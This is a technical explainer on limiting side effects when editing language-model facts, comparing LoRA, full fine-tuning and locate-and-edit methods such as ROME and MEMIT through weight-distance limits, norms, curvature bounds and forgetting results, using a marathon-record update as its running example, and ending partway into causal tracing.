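# Limiting how far fine-tuning moves a model from its initial weights: LoRA, full fine-tuning and locate-and-edit methods compared

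## What a targeted fix is and three ways to change the weights

A large language model is a function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, most of which are arranged in matrices. Training on a huge body of text sets the weights so that the model predicts each next token (a word or part of one) as accurately as possible. Everything the trained model can do, including naming capitals and record holders, depends on these weights. Fine-tuning starts from them and trains the model further on a smaller set of examples. A targeted fix, which the research literature usually calls a model edit or knowledge edit, changes the weights to alter one fact or behaviour and leave everything else as it was.

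In April 2026 Sabastian Sawe ran the men's marathon in London in 1:59:30, 65 seconds faster than the record Kelvin Kiptum had set in Chicago in 2023 (World Athletics, *Ratified*, 2026). A model whose training text ends before that day will complete "The holder of the men's marathon world record is" with Kiptum, if it has the fact at all. After a targeted fix it should answer Sawe, but still answer Tigst Assefa for the women-only marathon record, which she already held and improved on the same day, and Mondo Duplantis for the pole vault. *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models* (Zhu, Rawat and colleagues, 2020) introduced the task with the marathon record, with Eliud Kipchoge as the holder to be replaced. In the paper's notation, the initial weights θ0 encode a collection of facts, and the new weights should encode the same collection with a small subset replaced.

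### Why a fix has side effects

Zhu and colleagues describe each fact as spread over many weights, and each weight as affecting many facts. Training on the fix alone minimises the average error on sentences about Sawe. The objective includes no sentences about Assefa or Duplantis, so a model that answers "Sawe" scores the same whether or not it still gets the pole vault right.

The mechanism is visible in a single layer, which multiplies an input vector x by a matrix W. By the chain rule, the gradient of the error with respect to W for one token is g xᵀ, a column vector times a row vector, where g is the gradient at the layer's output. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (Liu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) uses this standard result in its analysis of forgetting. One plain gradient step with learning rate η therefore changes W by −η g xᵀ. If the layer then receives a different vector x′, from the pole vault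 prompt, its output moves by −η g (x·x′), which is zero only if g is zero or the two inputs are perpendicular. Two prompts that both ask for the holder of an athletics record are unlikely to produce perpendicular vectors.

Zhu and colleagues found that changing a few facts can severely reduce a model's accuracy on other facts, even when most of its weights are frozen. They changed 32 facts in BERT-Base, a model with 110 million weights and 12 Transformer blocks (the repeated units that make up such a model), by training only one block, with no limit on how far its weights could move. When they trained the last block, accuracy on the changed facts reached 82.5%, but accuracy on the other facts fell from 50.5% to 1.1%. When they trained the sixth block instead, accuracy on the other facts fell to 15.1%.

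Their remedy was to keep the new weights θ near the old weights θ0 by minimising the error on the fix subject to ‖θ − θ0‖ ≤ δ. Here ‖θ − θ0‖ is the weight distance and δ is the distance limit (written ε when it applies to each weight separately). Whenever a training step takes the weights past the limit, the method pulls them back. Because the error on the other facts varies continuously with the weights, it cannot change much if the weights stay close enough to θ0. The limit must be large enough for the model to stop answering Kiptum, but small enough to restrict the weights.

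### Three ways to change the weights

Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Each training step shows the model a sentence about Sawe, computes the gradient for all the weights and updates them. The resulting change contains as many numbers as the model has weights, which is 175 billion for GPT-3. The resources this requires have affected which methods studies test. For example, *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) leaves out full fine-tuning because it takes too many resources to run for individual edits, and tests a less demanding method instead.

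Localised fine-tuning applies the same gradient training to one layer or one matrix and freezes the rest. The BERT-Base experiment above used this method. Editing studies often label such results simply "fine-tuning", so readers can't tell from the label which weights could change. Two common single-layer baselines are FT-L, which limits how far the weights can move, and FT-M, which trains on all the tokens of the answer ("Sabastian Sawe" takes several). *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) classes both as fine-tuning, along with LoRA, which works quite differently.

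LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, comes from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*. It freezes the initial matrix W0, of size d by k, and trains two thin matrices beside it, B of size d by r and A of size r by k. The layer then uses

W = W0 + (α/r)BA

where the rank r is small and α is a constant that the user picks. A starts out random and B starts at zero, so training begins at exactly the initial weights. A matrix of 4096 by 4096 has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, B and A together have 16 × (4096 + 4096) = 131,072, or 1/128 of that. Afterwards one can add the product into W0, and the model runs at its old speed. The factor α/r scales the change: as He, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, explain, dividing by r makes the size of the change depend mainly on α and not on the rank. But it is a scale and not a ceiling. The entries of B and A can grow for as long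 as training pushes them.

Locate-and-edit methods start from a hypothesis about where a model stores facts. ROME is based on the assumption that an MLP layer (the part of a Transformer block that processes each token position separately) holds the fact, and it makes a rank-one change there. According to *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026), MEMIT builds on ROME, handles batches of facts and spreads the change over several MLP layers. For the marathon fix, MEMIT takes the model's internal vector at the last token of the subject, "men's marathon world record", and uses gradient descent to find a replacement vector that would make the model answer "Sawe". A formula then turns this vector into weight changes. Someone has to specify which words are the subject, which gradient training does not require. Hewitt, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Model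 Editing with Canonical Examples* that MEMIT did far better on facts with that information than without it.

### Measuring the change

A distance limit means little until one states the norm, the rule that turns a matrix of changes ΔW = W − W0 into a single number. Suppose a fix changes a 2 by 2 matrix by

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Row 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The elementwise norm is the largest change to any single weight, here 0.2. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the summed squares, √(0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.04) ≈ 0.316. The spectral norm is the greatest length ΔW can give an input of length one, here 0.3, which it reaches when the input's two components are equal. Flipping the sign of the lower-right entry leaves the first two norms unchanged but lowers the spectral norm to about 0.224, because the changes no longer reinforce each other.

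The same limit on each weight allows a larger total change in a larger matrix. With a limit of 0.001 per weight, a 4096 by 4096 matrix can still move a Frobenius distance of about 4.1. Zhu and colleagues tried limiting either the change in each weight or the square root of the summed squared changes, and limiting each weight gave consistently more stable results.

All three norms look at weights only. KL divergence looks at what comes out. Imagine a vocabulary of two words, Assefa and Sawe, and the prompt about the women-only record. The initial model gives them probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the fixed model gives 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence of the new model from the initial one is

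0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1) ≈ 0.31

The KL divergence would be zero if the probabilities had not changed. Swapping the two models gives about 0.23. The value also depends on the choice of prompts. A weight change that doesn't affect the output on any test prompt has a KL divergence of zero on those prompts, however large it is in any norm. Hewitt and colleagues penalized KL divergence on general text during training to limit changes in the outputs without limiting the weights directly.

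### Few parameters, low rank, small distance

Having few trainable parameters, having low rank and being small are three different properties of a weight change, though people tend to confuse them. Rank counts the independent directions in which a matrix can move its output. A rank-one change can move the output only along one line, whatever the input. The table shows five ways to change the same 4096 by 4096 matrix.

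| Change | Trainable numbers | Rank | Frobenius distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add one trained number c to every diagonal entry | 1 | 4096 | 64 × the size of c |
| LoRA at rank 16 | 131,072 | at most 16 | no ceiling |
| RandLoRA with random factors of rank 128 | 135,168 | up to 4096 | no ceiling |
| Full fine-tuning, one plain gradient step on one token | 16,777,216 | 1 | set by the learning rate |
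| Full fine-tuning with distance limit δ | 16,777,216 | up to 4096 | at most δ |

The diagonal case is artificial, but *RandLoRA* (Albert, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a working method that adds up many fixed random low-rank products and trains only the coefficients that scale them. The change can reach full rank with nearly the same number of trainable parameters as LoRA at rank 16. Albert, Zhang and colleagues built the method to find out whether LoRA falls short of full fine-tuning on some tasks because it has too few parameters or because its rank is too low. The gap shrank when they raised the rank.

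Even when every weight is trainable, the rank of the change depends on the optimiser. *Bi-Phase Training* (2026) tracks this rank when all weights train from scratch. With plain stochastic gradient descent, the rank of the first step depends on the batch size, as the formula g xᵀ suggests, because each token contributes at most one direction. With Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight, the rank is high from the first step.

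A fourth, separate property is that few weights *change*. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards or preferences. Training could change every weight, but between 68.5% and 96% of them stayed within 0.00001 of their initial values. In the four models whose rank the paper reports, the changes averaged over 99% of the maximum possible rank. A rank-16 LoRA change has low rank but tends to alter nearly every entry of the matrix.

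When someone recommends LoRA for a fix because it "barely changes the model", it is fair to ask what kind of change they mean. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compares LoRA with five other adapter methods in twelve settings, and LoRA had the lowest average forgetting in nine. In one of the other three, where the selection procedure had produced an unusually high learning rate for LoRA, its structure did not prevent it from having the most forgetting of all six methods.

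### Measuring success and side effects

Reliability is whether the edit works on its own prompt, the one about the holder of the men's marathon record. Generalisation is whether it works on rephrasings, such as "Who has run the fastest official marathon?" Huang and colleagues call reliability "efficacy" and broaden generalisation to include yes-or-no, multiple-choice and reversed questions. They add portability, which is whether the edit carries over to the consequences of the new fact. For example, the model's answer to the question of which city the current holder set the record in should change from Chicago to London. The definition of success is partly a convention. Hewitt and colleagues required a model to put at least 20% of its probability on the correct capital of a country, but only 5% on the correct chief executive of a company.

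Locality is whether the answers to unrelated prompts stay the same after an edit. Huang and colleagues score it as the share of answers that don't change, so an unchanged wrong answer raises the score. Zhu's measure is accuracy on the unmodified facts, which counts only correct answers, so the two figures are not interchangeable. The choice of prompts also matters, because a model that now answers "Sawe" to every question about marathons could still pass a locality test made up of chemistry questions. Hewitt and colleagues wrote "hard negatives", which are texts close to the edit where the edit should not apply. For the marathon edit, a question about the women-only record would be a hard negative.

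Capability is the edited model's score on general benchmarks unrelated to the edit. Forgetting is the loss, after fine-tuning, of performance the initial model had. Liu and colleagues, for example, track forgetting in GPT-2 by measuring its error on text like its original training data.

### Why one run per method misleads

Every method has settings, above all the learning rate, that trade success against side effects. Suppose four runs of one method succeed on 60, 80, 78 and 95% of edits and lose 1, 2, 4 and 9 points of capability. The third run is worse than the second on both measures. The other three form the method's Pareto frontier, the runs that no other run of the method beats on both success and side effects. Comparing two methods means comparing their frontiers, because a comparison of one run from each may only reflect where on its frontier each run sits.

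*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT-Base on a series of tasks and reports average forgetting of 19.9% for full fine-tuning and 0.6% for LoRA. But full fine-tuning also reached a higher average accuracy, 64.5% against LoRA's 59.5%, and the comparison can't show how much it would have forgotten if it had stopped at 59.5%. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) makes a more even comparison, using a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model and rank-16 LoRA on the attention matrices. On the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, the model learned 168 new answers with each method, but lost 188 old ones with full fine-tuning and 176 with LoRA. On medical questions, it lost slightly more with LoRA.

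Using the same learning rate for both methods does not solve this problem. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that the best learning rate for LoRA is typically about 33 times the best one for full fine-tuning, so a shared rate will usually suit one of them badly. Choosing the rate at which each method learns best does not solve it either. Liu and colleagues did this and reproduced the common finding that LoRA learns less and forgets less. But when they included every run in a learning-rate sweep, along with checkpoints from partway through each run, full fine-tuning offered a better trade-off between learning and forgetting than LoRA, because full fine-tuning also learns less and forgets less at a lower learning rate.

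An alternative that takes less computation is to set a limit on side effects and compare success within it. Hewitt and colleagues considered only models whose error on general text stayed within a set factor of the initial model's, such as 1.0001, and tried ten random settings for each combination of task, model and method. Their results still vary a good deal from one model size to the next, which they attribute to the difficulty of finding good settings. The quality of a frontier, or of a point on one, depends on how well the settings were searched.

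## What a limit on weight change guarantees, and how it is imposed

Zhu and colleagues derive their distance limit from a more direct one, on the damage to the facts that should stay as they are. Suppose there are m training sentences for the new facts and n sentences for the facts that should stay, and let L(x; θ) be the loss (the error that training minimises) on sentence x. The ideal fix would

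minimise (1/m) Σ L(x; θ) over the sentences for the new facts,

subject to (1/n) Σ [L(x′; θ) − L(x′; θ0)] ≤ τ over the sentences for the other facts,

where τ is the average extra loss one will accept.

Enforcing this constraint takes a lot of computation. One of the two datasets in the paper holds 34,039 facts and about 1.28 million training sentences, so checking a single step of a fix to 32 facts would require running the model over more than a million sentences. For a general-purpose model, nobody has a list of all the facts to protect. Zhu and colleagues therefore replace the constraint with ‖θ − θ0‖ ≤ δ, which a program can check using only the weights.

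The replacement relies on the loss being continuous around θ0, which guarantees that for any tolerance τ some δ is small enough, but doesn't give its value. Zhu and colleagues tried a range of limits and kept the one with the best average of accuracy on changed and unchanged facts. On BERT-Base, limits between 0.001 and 0.004 per weight covered most of the trade-off between the two accuracies. So the unchanged facts aren't used in training, but they are still needed to choose δ.

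Even the ideal constraint limits only the average increase in loss. With one sentence for each of 34,039 facts and τ = 0.001, the total loss can rise by about 34. Dividing the probability of a correct answer by a thousand raises the loss by ln 1000 ≈ 6.9, so a fix could nearly erase four facts, quite possibly the other marathon records, and stay within the limit.

### Estimating the damage from curvature

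How much forgetting can a change of length δ cause? Write Δ = θ − θ0 for the change, and let L now mean the average loss on the facts to protect. A Taylor expansion around the initial weights gives

L(θ0 + Δ) − L(θ0) ≈ ∇LᵀΔ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ

where ∇L is the slope of the loss at θ0 and H, the Hessian, is the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. If the initial weights sit at a minimum, the slope is zero and only ½ ΔᵀHΔ remains. Let λmax be the largest eigenvalue of H, the curvature in the sharpest direction. A change of Euclidean length at most δ then has an estimated cost of at most

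½ λmax δ²

and halving the limit cuts this ceiling to a quarter. With a limit of ε on each of p weights, the Euclidean length can reach ε√p, so the ceiling becomes ½ λmax p ε². It grows with the number of trainable weights, which is one reason why a limit that suits a single layer may be far too loose for a whole model.

The ceiling assumes that the change lies along the worst direction, and changes along most other directions may cause much less forgetting. *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (2020) analyses forgetting through λmax, but notes that if the change spreads evenly over all the eigenvectors of H, the sum of the eigenvalues tracks forgetting better than the largest one. Take a model with a million weights, in which ten directions have curvature 100 and the rest are flat. At the same weight distance, δ = 0.1, a change along one of the ten directions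 raises the loss by 0.5, a change spread evenly over all million raises it by 0.000005, and a change along a flat direction doesn't raise it at all. Real fixes probably don't spread evenly, since the gradient for "Sawe" comes from inputs that resemble those for "Assefa", but only experiments can show how close this brings them to the ceiling (later experiments test whether weight distance predicts forgetting at all).

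The estimate can fail when Δ is large, because the expansion drops terms of third order and above, and doubling Δ multiplies a cubic term by eight but the quadratic term only by four. It can also fail because H describes the curvature only at θ0. The ceiling would be a guarantee if λmax were the largest curvature anywhere within distance δ of θ0, but that cannot be computed for a large language model.

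The guarantee can also fail because the loss was not at a minimum to begin with. Zhu and colleagues assume that it was, reasoning that changing a few facts barely alters the loss on the rest, and Liu and colleagues assume the same of a model fresh from pretraining. Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026), in *CrispEdit*, object that developers rarely train language models to convergence, and that any dataset chosen to represent what should be protected is only a stand-in for the original training data. Zhu's figures support the objection for off-the-shelf models. Pretrained BERT-Base got 28.85% of the facts right, and further training on them raised this to 50.50%, so the pretrained weights cannot have been at a minimum for those facts.

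If the loss has a nonzero slope at the initial weights, the ceiling becomes ‖∇L‖δ + ½ λmax δ². Suppose the slope has length 0.1 and λmax is 10. At δ = 0.01, the slope can add 0.001 and the curvature 0.0005. At δ = 0.001, the slope can add twenty times as much as the curvature. Tightening the limit therefore reduces the damage, but it also makes the slope term, which the curvature-only formula leaves out, larger relative to the curvature term. *Norm-Bounded Low-Rank Adaptation* (Wang, Dvijotham and Manchester, 2025) instead keeps only the slope term. For a change ΔW to one layer, this is the average of (∂L/∂y)ᵀΔW x over the old data, where x is the layer's input and y its output. The paper argues that the norm of ΔW is the natural thing to control, since the initial model fixes x and ∂L/∂y.

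Ikram and colleagues remove the slope by measuring damage differently. Their Bregman divergence is the change in loss minus its linear part in the model's outputs, so its slope at θ0 is zero whether or not the initial model has converged. For the cross-entropy loss used to train language models, this is the KL divergence of the initial model from the new one, the direction that gave about 0.23 in the two-word example. Its second-order estimate is ½ ΔᵀGΔ, where G is the Gauss-Newton matrix, which is related to H but never has negative curvature when the loss is convex in the outputs. However, a limit on this divergence controls change in the outputs rather than harm, because the loss can still rise by the linear part that the definition removed.

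An exact relation between distance and forgetting exists in much simpler models. In *Exploring the Impact of Parameter Update Magnitude on Forgetting and Generalization*, He, Bai and Yang (2026) derive expected forgetting for linear regression with Gaussian inputs, where the squared loss is quadratic, so a second-order expansion is exact. They show that if the two tasks have similar solutions, and a condition on noise, sample size and the size of the weights holds, training a small group of weights and freezing the rest causes less forgetting than training all of them. The derivation does not automatically carry over to a Transformer, whose loss is not quadratic.

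### Weighting the distance by importance

The plain limit treats a weight that every fact depends on like a weight that none does. The natural refinement is to charge more for moving the important ones. Zhu and colleagues note that with cross-entropy loss, at the minimum, the curvature matrix is the Fisher information F. Its diagonal entry for a weight is the average squared gradient of the log-probability with respect to that weight, so it is large when small movements of the weight alter the model's predictions. The constraint becomes

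½ ΔᵀFΔ ≤ τ

and the permitted region changes from a ball to an ellipsoid, narrow in sensitive directions and long in insensitive ones. If two weights have Fisher values of 100 and 0.01, with no interaction between them, and τ is 0.005, the first may move by 0.01 on its own and the second by 1.

The full matrix for BERT-Base would have 110 million rows and as many columns. Zhu and colleagues tried an approximation computed with batches of 128 sentences, but it did no better than the plain elementwise limit. They leave a fuller test to future work. Averaging gradients over a batch before squaring them may explain the result, because opposite signs cancel and sensitive weights then look safe to change, but the paper does not establish this.

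Ikram and colleagues make the idea practical with K-FAC, which approximates each layer's curvature with two smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. A 4096 by 16384 layer has 67 million weights, so its full curvature matrix would have about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ entries, while the two smaller matrices have 285 million in total. CrispEdit then finds the directions of highest curvature that together account for a chosen share of the total, and removes the components along them from every gradient used to make the edit. With the curvature already stored, 3,000 edits took six minutes on one Nvidia A40 GPU, and the paper reports an average capability loss below 1%.

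This method does need data about what to protect, but only once. It also doesn't limit how far the weights can move along directions that were flat at θ0, and if they move far enough, the stored curvature no longer applies. A distance limit and a curvature projection guard against different errors, and one could use both.

### One limit, two very different changes

Consider a single MLP matrix of 4096 by 16384, with 16,384 inputs and 4,096 outputs, and a limit of 0.00005 on the change to each weight. If every weight moves by the full amount, the Frobenius norm of the change is

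0.00005 × √(4096 × 16384) = 0.00005 × 8192 ≈ 0.41

whatever the signs. The spectral norm depends on the signs entirely. If they follow a rank-one pattern, where the sign of each entry is a row sign times a column sign, all the entries can reinforce each other and the spectral norm is also 0.41. If the signs are random, it is close to

0.00005 × (√4096 + √16384) = 0.00005 × (64 + 128) ≈ 0.01

or about one fortieth as much.

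An ordinary fix produces the rank-one pattern. Liu and colleagues treat Adam as a variant of a sign method, which moves every weight by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. The gradient for one token is g xᵀ, so the sign of its entry in row i and column j is the sign of gᵢ times the sign of xⱼ. The first step of an Adam-trained fix on a single token is therefore close to the rank-one worst case that the elementwise limit permits. Longer answers and batches of rephrasings mix several such patterns, which raises the rank and lowers the spectral norm.

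If an unrelated prompt is treated as an input of length one in a random direction, either change alters the output by about 0.41/√16384 ≈ 0.003, because the average effect over random directions depends only on the Frobenius norm. The two changes differ on inputs that resemble the one in the fix, where the aligned change can have more than a hundred times its average effect. A locality test on distant topics would therefore hardly distinguish them, but a question about the women-only marathon record might.

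### Clamping, projecting and penalising

The simplest way to impose an elementwise limit is to clamp after every training step:

θ ← θ0 + min(max(θ − θ0, −ε), ε)

with the minimum and maximum applied to each weight separately. If a weight starts at 0.02000, the limit is 0.00005 and a step takes it to 0.02012, the clamp returns it to 0.02005. The only extra cost is a copy of the initial weights. When the learning rate exceeds ε, an Adam-like step sends most weights straight to the boundary, and from then on training mainly decides which side of the interval each weight sits on.

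For a Euclidean or Frobenius limit, the corresponding step is projection onto a ball:

θ ← θ0 + (θ − θ0) × min(δ/‖θ − θ0‖, 1)

Rescaling shrinks the whole weight change by a single factor if its norm exceeds the limit, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. This preserves the direction of the change, which clamping can alter.

Gouk, Hospedales and Pontil (2020), in *Distance-Based Regularisation of Deep Networks for Fine-Tuning*, apply a separate projection to each layer, so the user can let some layers move further than others. Besides the Frobenius norm, they use the largest absolute row sum of the weight change, which is the most that any one output can move when no input exceeds one in magnitude. They impose this limit by rescaling any row that exceeds it instead of finding the nearest permitted point, which requires a sequential procedure that runs badly on a GPU. There is no proof that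 training with Adam under either projection converges to a good solution, but the limit still holds because the projection enforces it at every step.

A penalty is easier to add to existing code than a limit, but it guarantees less. L2-SP, which Gouk and colleagues credit to Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), adds λ‖θ − θ0‖² to the loss, which discourages distance from the initial weights but doesn't cap it. Training settles where the slope of the fix loss equals 2λ times the distance. With λ = 5, a fix whose loss has slope 1 at that point settles 0.1 from the initial weights, and one with slope 3 settles 0.3 away, so the facts that are hardest to change move the weights furthest. For linear models with convex losses, every λ corresponds to some distance limit, so the choice between penalty and limit makes no difference. Gouk and colleagues point out that this equivalence depends on training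 until the penalised loss stops improving. In deep learning, people usually stop when validation accuracy levels off, which in Gouk and colleagues' runs happened well before the loss had settled.

Their experiments on image networks support this. Many layers ended exactly at the limit under projection, but not under the penalty. When every layer of a ResNet-101 was trainable, accuracy on a dataset of aircraft types was 69.6% with the Frobenius projection, 60.2% with L2-SP and 51.8% with unrestricted fine-tuning. The projection and L2-SP were only about a percentage point apart on a texture dataset, and L2-SP did better on the Caltech objects dataset. These results favour a hard limit as protection against overfitting, but the comparison covered only accuracy on the new task, not forgetting.

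### Learning rate, early stopping and forgetting per step

A low learning rate and a short run also limit distance, even if no δ is set explicitly. Liu and colleagues describe each optimiser step as moving as far downhill as possible within a small ball of radius R around the current weights. Optimisers differ in the norm that defines this ball. For sign methods, and approximately for Adam, it is the elementwise norm. For Muon, a newer optimiser that gives all directions of a matrix roughly equal strength in each step, it is the spectral norm. After T steps, the weights are at most TR from where they started, measured in that norm. Ten sign steps at a learning rate of 0.000005 therefore satisfy the 0.00005 limit without any clamp.

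This implicit limit is usually loose, because steps in opposite directions cancel. Gouk and colleagues saw a related effect when they relaxed their explicit limits. Beyond some point, the distance-based measures of complexity stopped growing, which they attribute to early stopping. A limit has no effect on a run that never reaches it. The learning rate and the number of steps also affect how well the fix works, so one can't use them to adjust the distance alone.

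Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, bound forgetting one step at a time. With learning rate η and a current batch loss of ℓ, they prove that the loss on old data rises in a single step by at most

C₁ η √ℓ + C₂ η² ℓ

for constants C₁ and C₂. The argument first bounds the change in the log-probability of any old answer by the length of the step, which under plain gradient descent is η times the length of the gradient. It then bounds the gradient. For cross-entropy, the gradient depends on the gap between the predicted and the target probabilities, and Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, bounds that gap by the square root of the KL divergence, which is at most the loss.

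For the marathon fix, the bound is largest at the start. A model that gives "Sawe" a probability of 0.0001 has a loss of 9.2, and one that gives it 0.9 has a loss of 0.105. The square roots of these losses differ by a factor of about nine, so at a constant learning rate the first step could do about nine times as much damage as a late one. Prashant and colleagues set the learning rate to κ/√ℓ, where κ is a constant. This makes the bound's leading term the same at every step, so its total over T steps is proportional to Tκ.

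The proof assumes bounded inputs, smooth activation functions and weights that stay in a bounded region throughout training. It covers plain gradient descent, while the experiments use AdamW. The constants come from worst cases over all inputs and nobody has computed them for a real model, so the formula yields no usable number. Prashant and colleagues say they do not claim the bound is tight. The bound also adds up the lengths of all the training steps, so it would be large for weights that moved away and then returned, even if the model forgot nothing. A limit on the final distance would correctly exclude that movement.

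The schedule worked well as a training method. The table gives the reported results for teaching two models facts about invented authors, using full fine-tuning with no hard distance limit. The second figure in each cell is the average change on four general benchmarks, in percentage points.

| How the change was restrained | Qwen3-4B: new facts / benchmarks | Llama-3-8B: new facts / benchmarks |
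|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 83.5% / −9.6 | 83.3% / −9.0 |
| Penalty towards initial weights | 83.5% / −5.4 | 82.8% / −6.4 |
| Low learning rate | 65.8% / −1.5 | 69.5% / −1.4 |
| Averaging initial and final weights | 82.5% / −15.7 | 80.8% / −20.2 |
| Loss-adaptive learning rate | 83.3% / +0.1 | 84.3% / −1.2 |

The penalty removed between a quarter and a half of the forgetting while barely reducing success. The low learning rate removed most of the forgetting, but the models learned far fewer of the facts. Averaging did worst, even though it shortens whatever change training made. For each baseline, Prashant and colleagues report the checkpoint that scored best on the new facts, which may have been one with a very large change for averaging to shorten. A penalised run with slightly lower accuracy might also have forgotten much less, but this selection rule would have excluded it.

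### Limits on a LoRA update

LoRA's change to a matrix is (α/r)BA, and a distance limit has to apply to this product. It is tempting to clamp the steps of B and A instead, since those are the numbers that training updates. But a step of dB in one factor and dA in the other changes the product by

dB·A + B·dA + dB·dA

so the effect of a step on B depends on the size of A, and vice versa. Take factors that are single numbers. B = 1 with A = 1 gives the same model as B = 10 with A = 0.1. Raising A by 0.1 changes the product by 0.1 in the first case and by 1 in the second. The reverse also happens: while B is zero, as at the start of training, A can move any distance without affecting the model. Limits on the total size of both factors do imply some limit on the product, but it is a loose one that depends on the rank and on how the size happens to be divided between them.

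A limit on the product's Frobenius norm is easy to impose through the product's singular values, the amounts by which a matrix stretches inputs along its principal directions. The rank is the number of singular values that aren't zero, and the Frobenius norm is the square root of their summed squares. Suppose a proposed change has singular values of 3, 2 and 0.5, and we want a rank of at most 2 and a Frobenius norm of at most 1. Dropping the smallest value leaves 3 and 2, with norm √13 ≈ 3.61. Dividing both by 3.61 gives 0.83 and 0.55, with norm 1. Rescaling can't raise the rank, so the result is within both limits, and it is the closest such matrix to the proposed change in Frobenius distance.

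The product of LoRA's two thin matrices never exceeds rank r, so ordinary LoRA training needs only the rescaling. Truncation matters when the change comes from another source, such as a full gradient step or the sum of several adapters. One can find the norm of BA without forming the large matrix, because ‖BA‖² in the Frobenius norm equals the trace of (BᵀB)(AAᵀ), a product of two r by r matrices.

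Elementwise clamping does not combine with low rank in this way. Here is a rank-one change, in units of 0.0001, before and after a clamp at 2:

| | Before, column 1 | Before, column 2 | After, column 1 | After, column 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Row 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Before clamping, the second row is twice the first. Clamping breaks that proportion and raises the rank to 2, so no pair of rank-one factors can represent the result. Truncating it back to rank one gives a matrix whose lower-right entry is about 2.21, which is over the limit again. Halving the whole original matrix would keep it at rank one and within the limit, but then a single large entry determines how much the rest of the fix is scaled down.

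NB-LoRA, a method by Wang and colleagues, needs no correction steps because it computes the two factors from unrestricted trainable matrices with a formula whose output always stays within the limit. For single numbers, if a² + b² = 1, then 2ab is at most 1, so 2sab never exceeds s, whatever values training gives the underlying parameters. For matrices, the same construction keeps each singular value of the change within a chosen ceiling, and Wang and colleagues prove that it can produce every matrix that meets those ceilings. The user can therefore limit the spectral norm, the Frobenius norm or the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values.

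One test of NB-LoRA used a vision Transformer that had learned to classify ImageNet photographs. The test adapted two of the attention matrices in each block, along with a new output layer, to read house numbers. Ordinary LoRA learned the new task, but its accuracy on ImageNet fell from around 80% to below 10%. Much of that fall came before accuracy on house numbers had levelled off, so stopping early would not have solved the problem. NB-LoRA, with the nuclear norm of the change limited to a tenth of that of the initial matrix, learned the house numbers about as well and kept high accuracy on ImageNet. Several of the methods without a limit moved the weights more than ten times as far. This is good evidence that LoRA's low rank does not by itself limit forgetting, at least for a vision model and a new task so unlike the old one. VeRA, which trains only scaling vectors, also kept a reasonable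 balance between the two tasks without an explicit limit, so limiting the norm isn't the only remedy.

A hard limit also protects against a badly chosen learning rate. When Wang and colleagues trained LLaMA-3-70B on mathematics problems, LoRA and NB-LoRA scored 86.2% and 87.1% at a rate of 0.00005. At ten times that rate, LoRA's training failed, while NB-LoRA still reached 83.3%. How the limit is imposed also matters, because a method may stay far below the limit it guarantees. DeLoRA, an earlier method with a Frobenius limit, reached a norm of only about 2.5 under a nominal limit of 10, and its accuracy was about 10% lower than NB-LoRA's under the same limit.

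### Generalisation bounds based on distance

There are proven theorems that link distance from pretrained weights to performance, and it is easy to read them as guarantees against side effects. Gouk and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected loss of a fine-tuned network is at most its training loss plus two further terms. Leaving out constants and factors for the input size and the number of classes, the first is

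(Σⱼ Dⱼ/Bⱼ) × (Πⱼ 2Bⱼ) / √m

where Dⱼ is the distance limit for layer j, Bⱼ a limit on the size of its weights and m the number of training examples. The second depends only on m and the chosen level of confidence. The reasoning is that a small ball around the initial weights contains fewer different functions, so training has less opportunity to pick one that fits the examples by accident.

The expected loss here is the loss on new examples from the *same* source as the fine-tuning data. For the marathon fix, those are other sentences about Sawe's record, so the theorem is about generalisation to rephrasings. It doesn't cover locality, which concerns sentences from a different source, such as those on the pole vault. Gouk and colleagues mention the idea that weights which stay close to their initial values forget less about the original data, but they present it as an intuition behind earlier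 methods and don't prove it.

Even when its assumptions hold, the theorem guarantees little for a small fix. It assumes a loss between 0 and 1, so a bound above 1 guarantees nothing. At 95% confidence the last term is 3√(ln 40/(2m)), where m is the number of training examples. With fewer than 17 examples this term alone exceeds 1, however far the weights move. The distance term also contains a factor of two for every layer. Gouk and colleagues evaluated their bounds on a network with one convolutional layer and a linear classifier, trained on handwritten digits, and found them too loose to guarantee anything about test performance.

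## How locate-and-edit methods compute a change with few side effects

Locate-and-edit methods use a sample of a layer's normal inputs to calculate the direction of weight change that should least affect how the model handles ordinary text. They then move the weights as far in that direction as the fix requires, whereas a distance limit restricts the length of the change and leaves its direction to training. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME, the simplest of these methods, and a procedure for choosing the layer to edit.

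### Causal tracing

The procedure runs the model three times on one prompt, such as "The holder of the men's marathon world record is", which the model completes with "Kiptum". The clean run stores every internal vector. The corrupted run adds random noise to the vectors that represent the subject, "men's marathon world record", and the probability of "Kiptum" falls. The last run adds the same noise but restores one stored vector, at one token and one layer. If the probability of "Kiptum" recovers, that vector carries information the model uses to name the holder.

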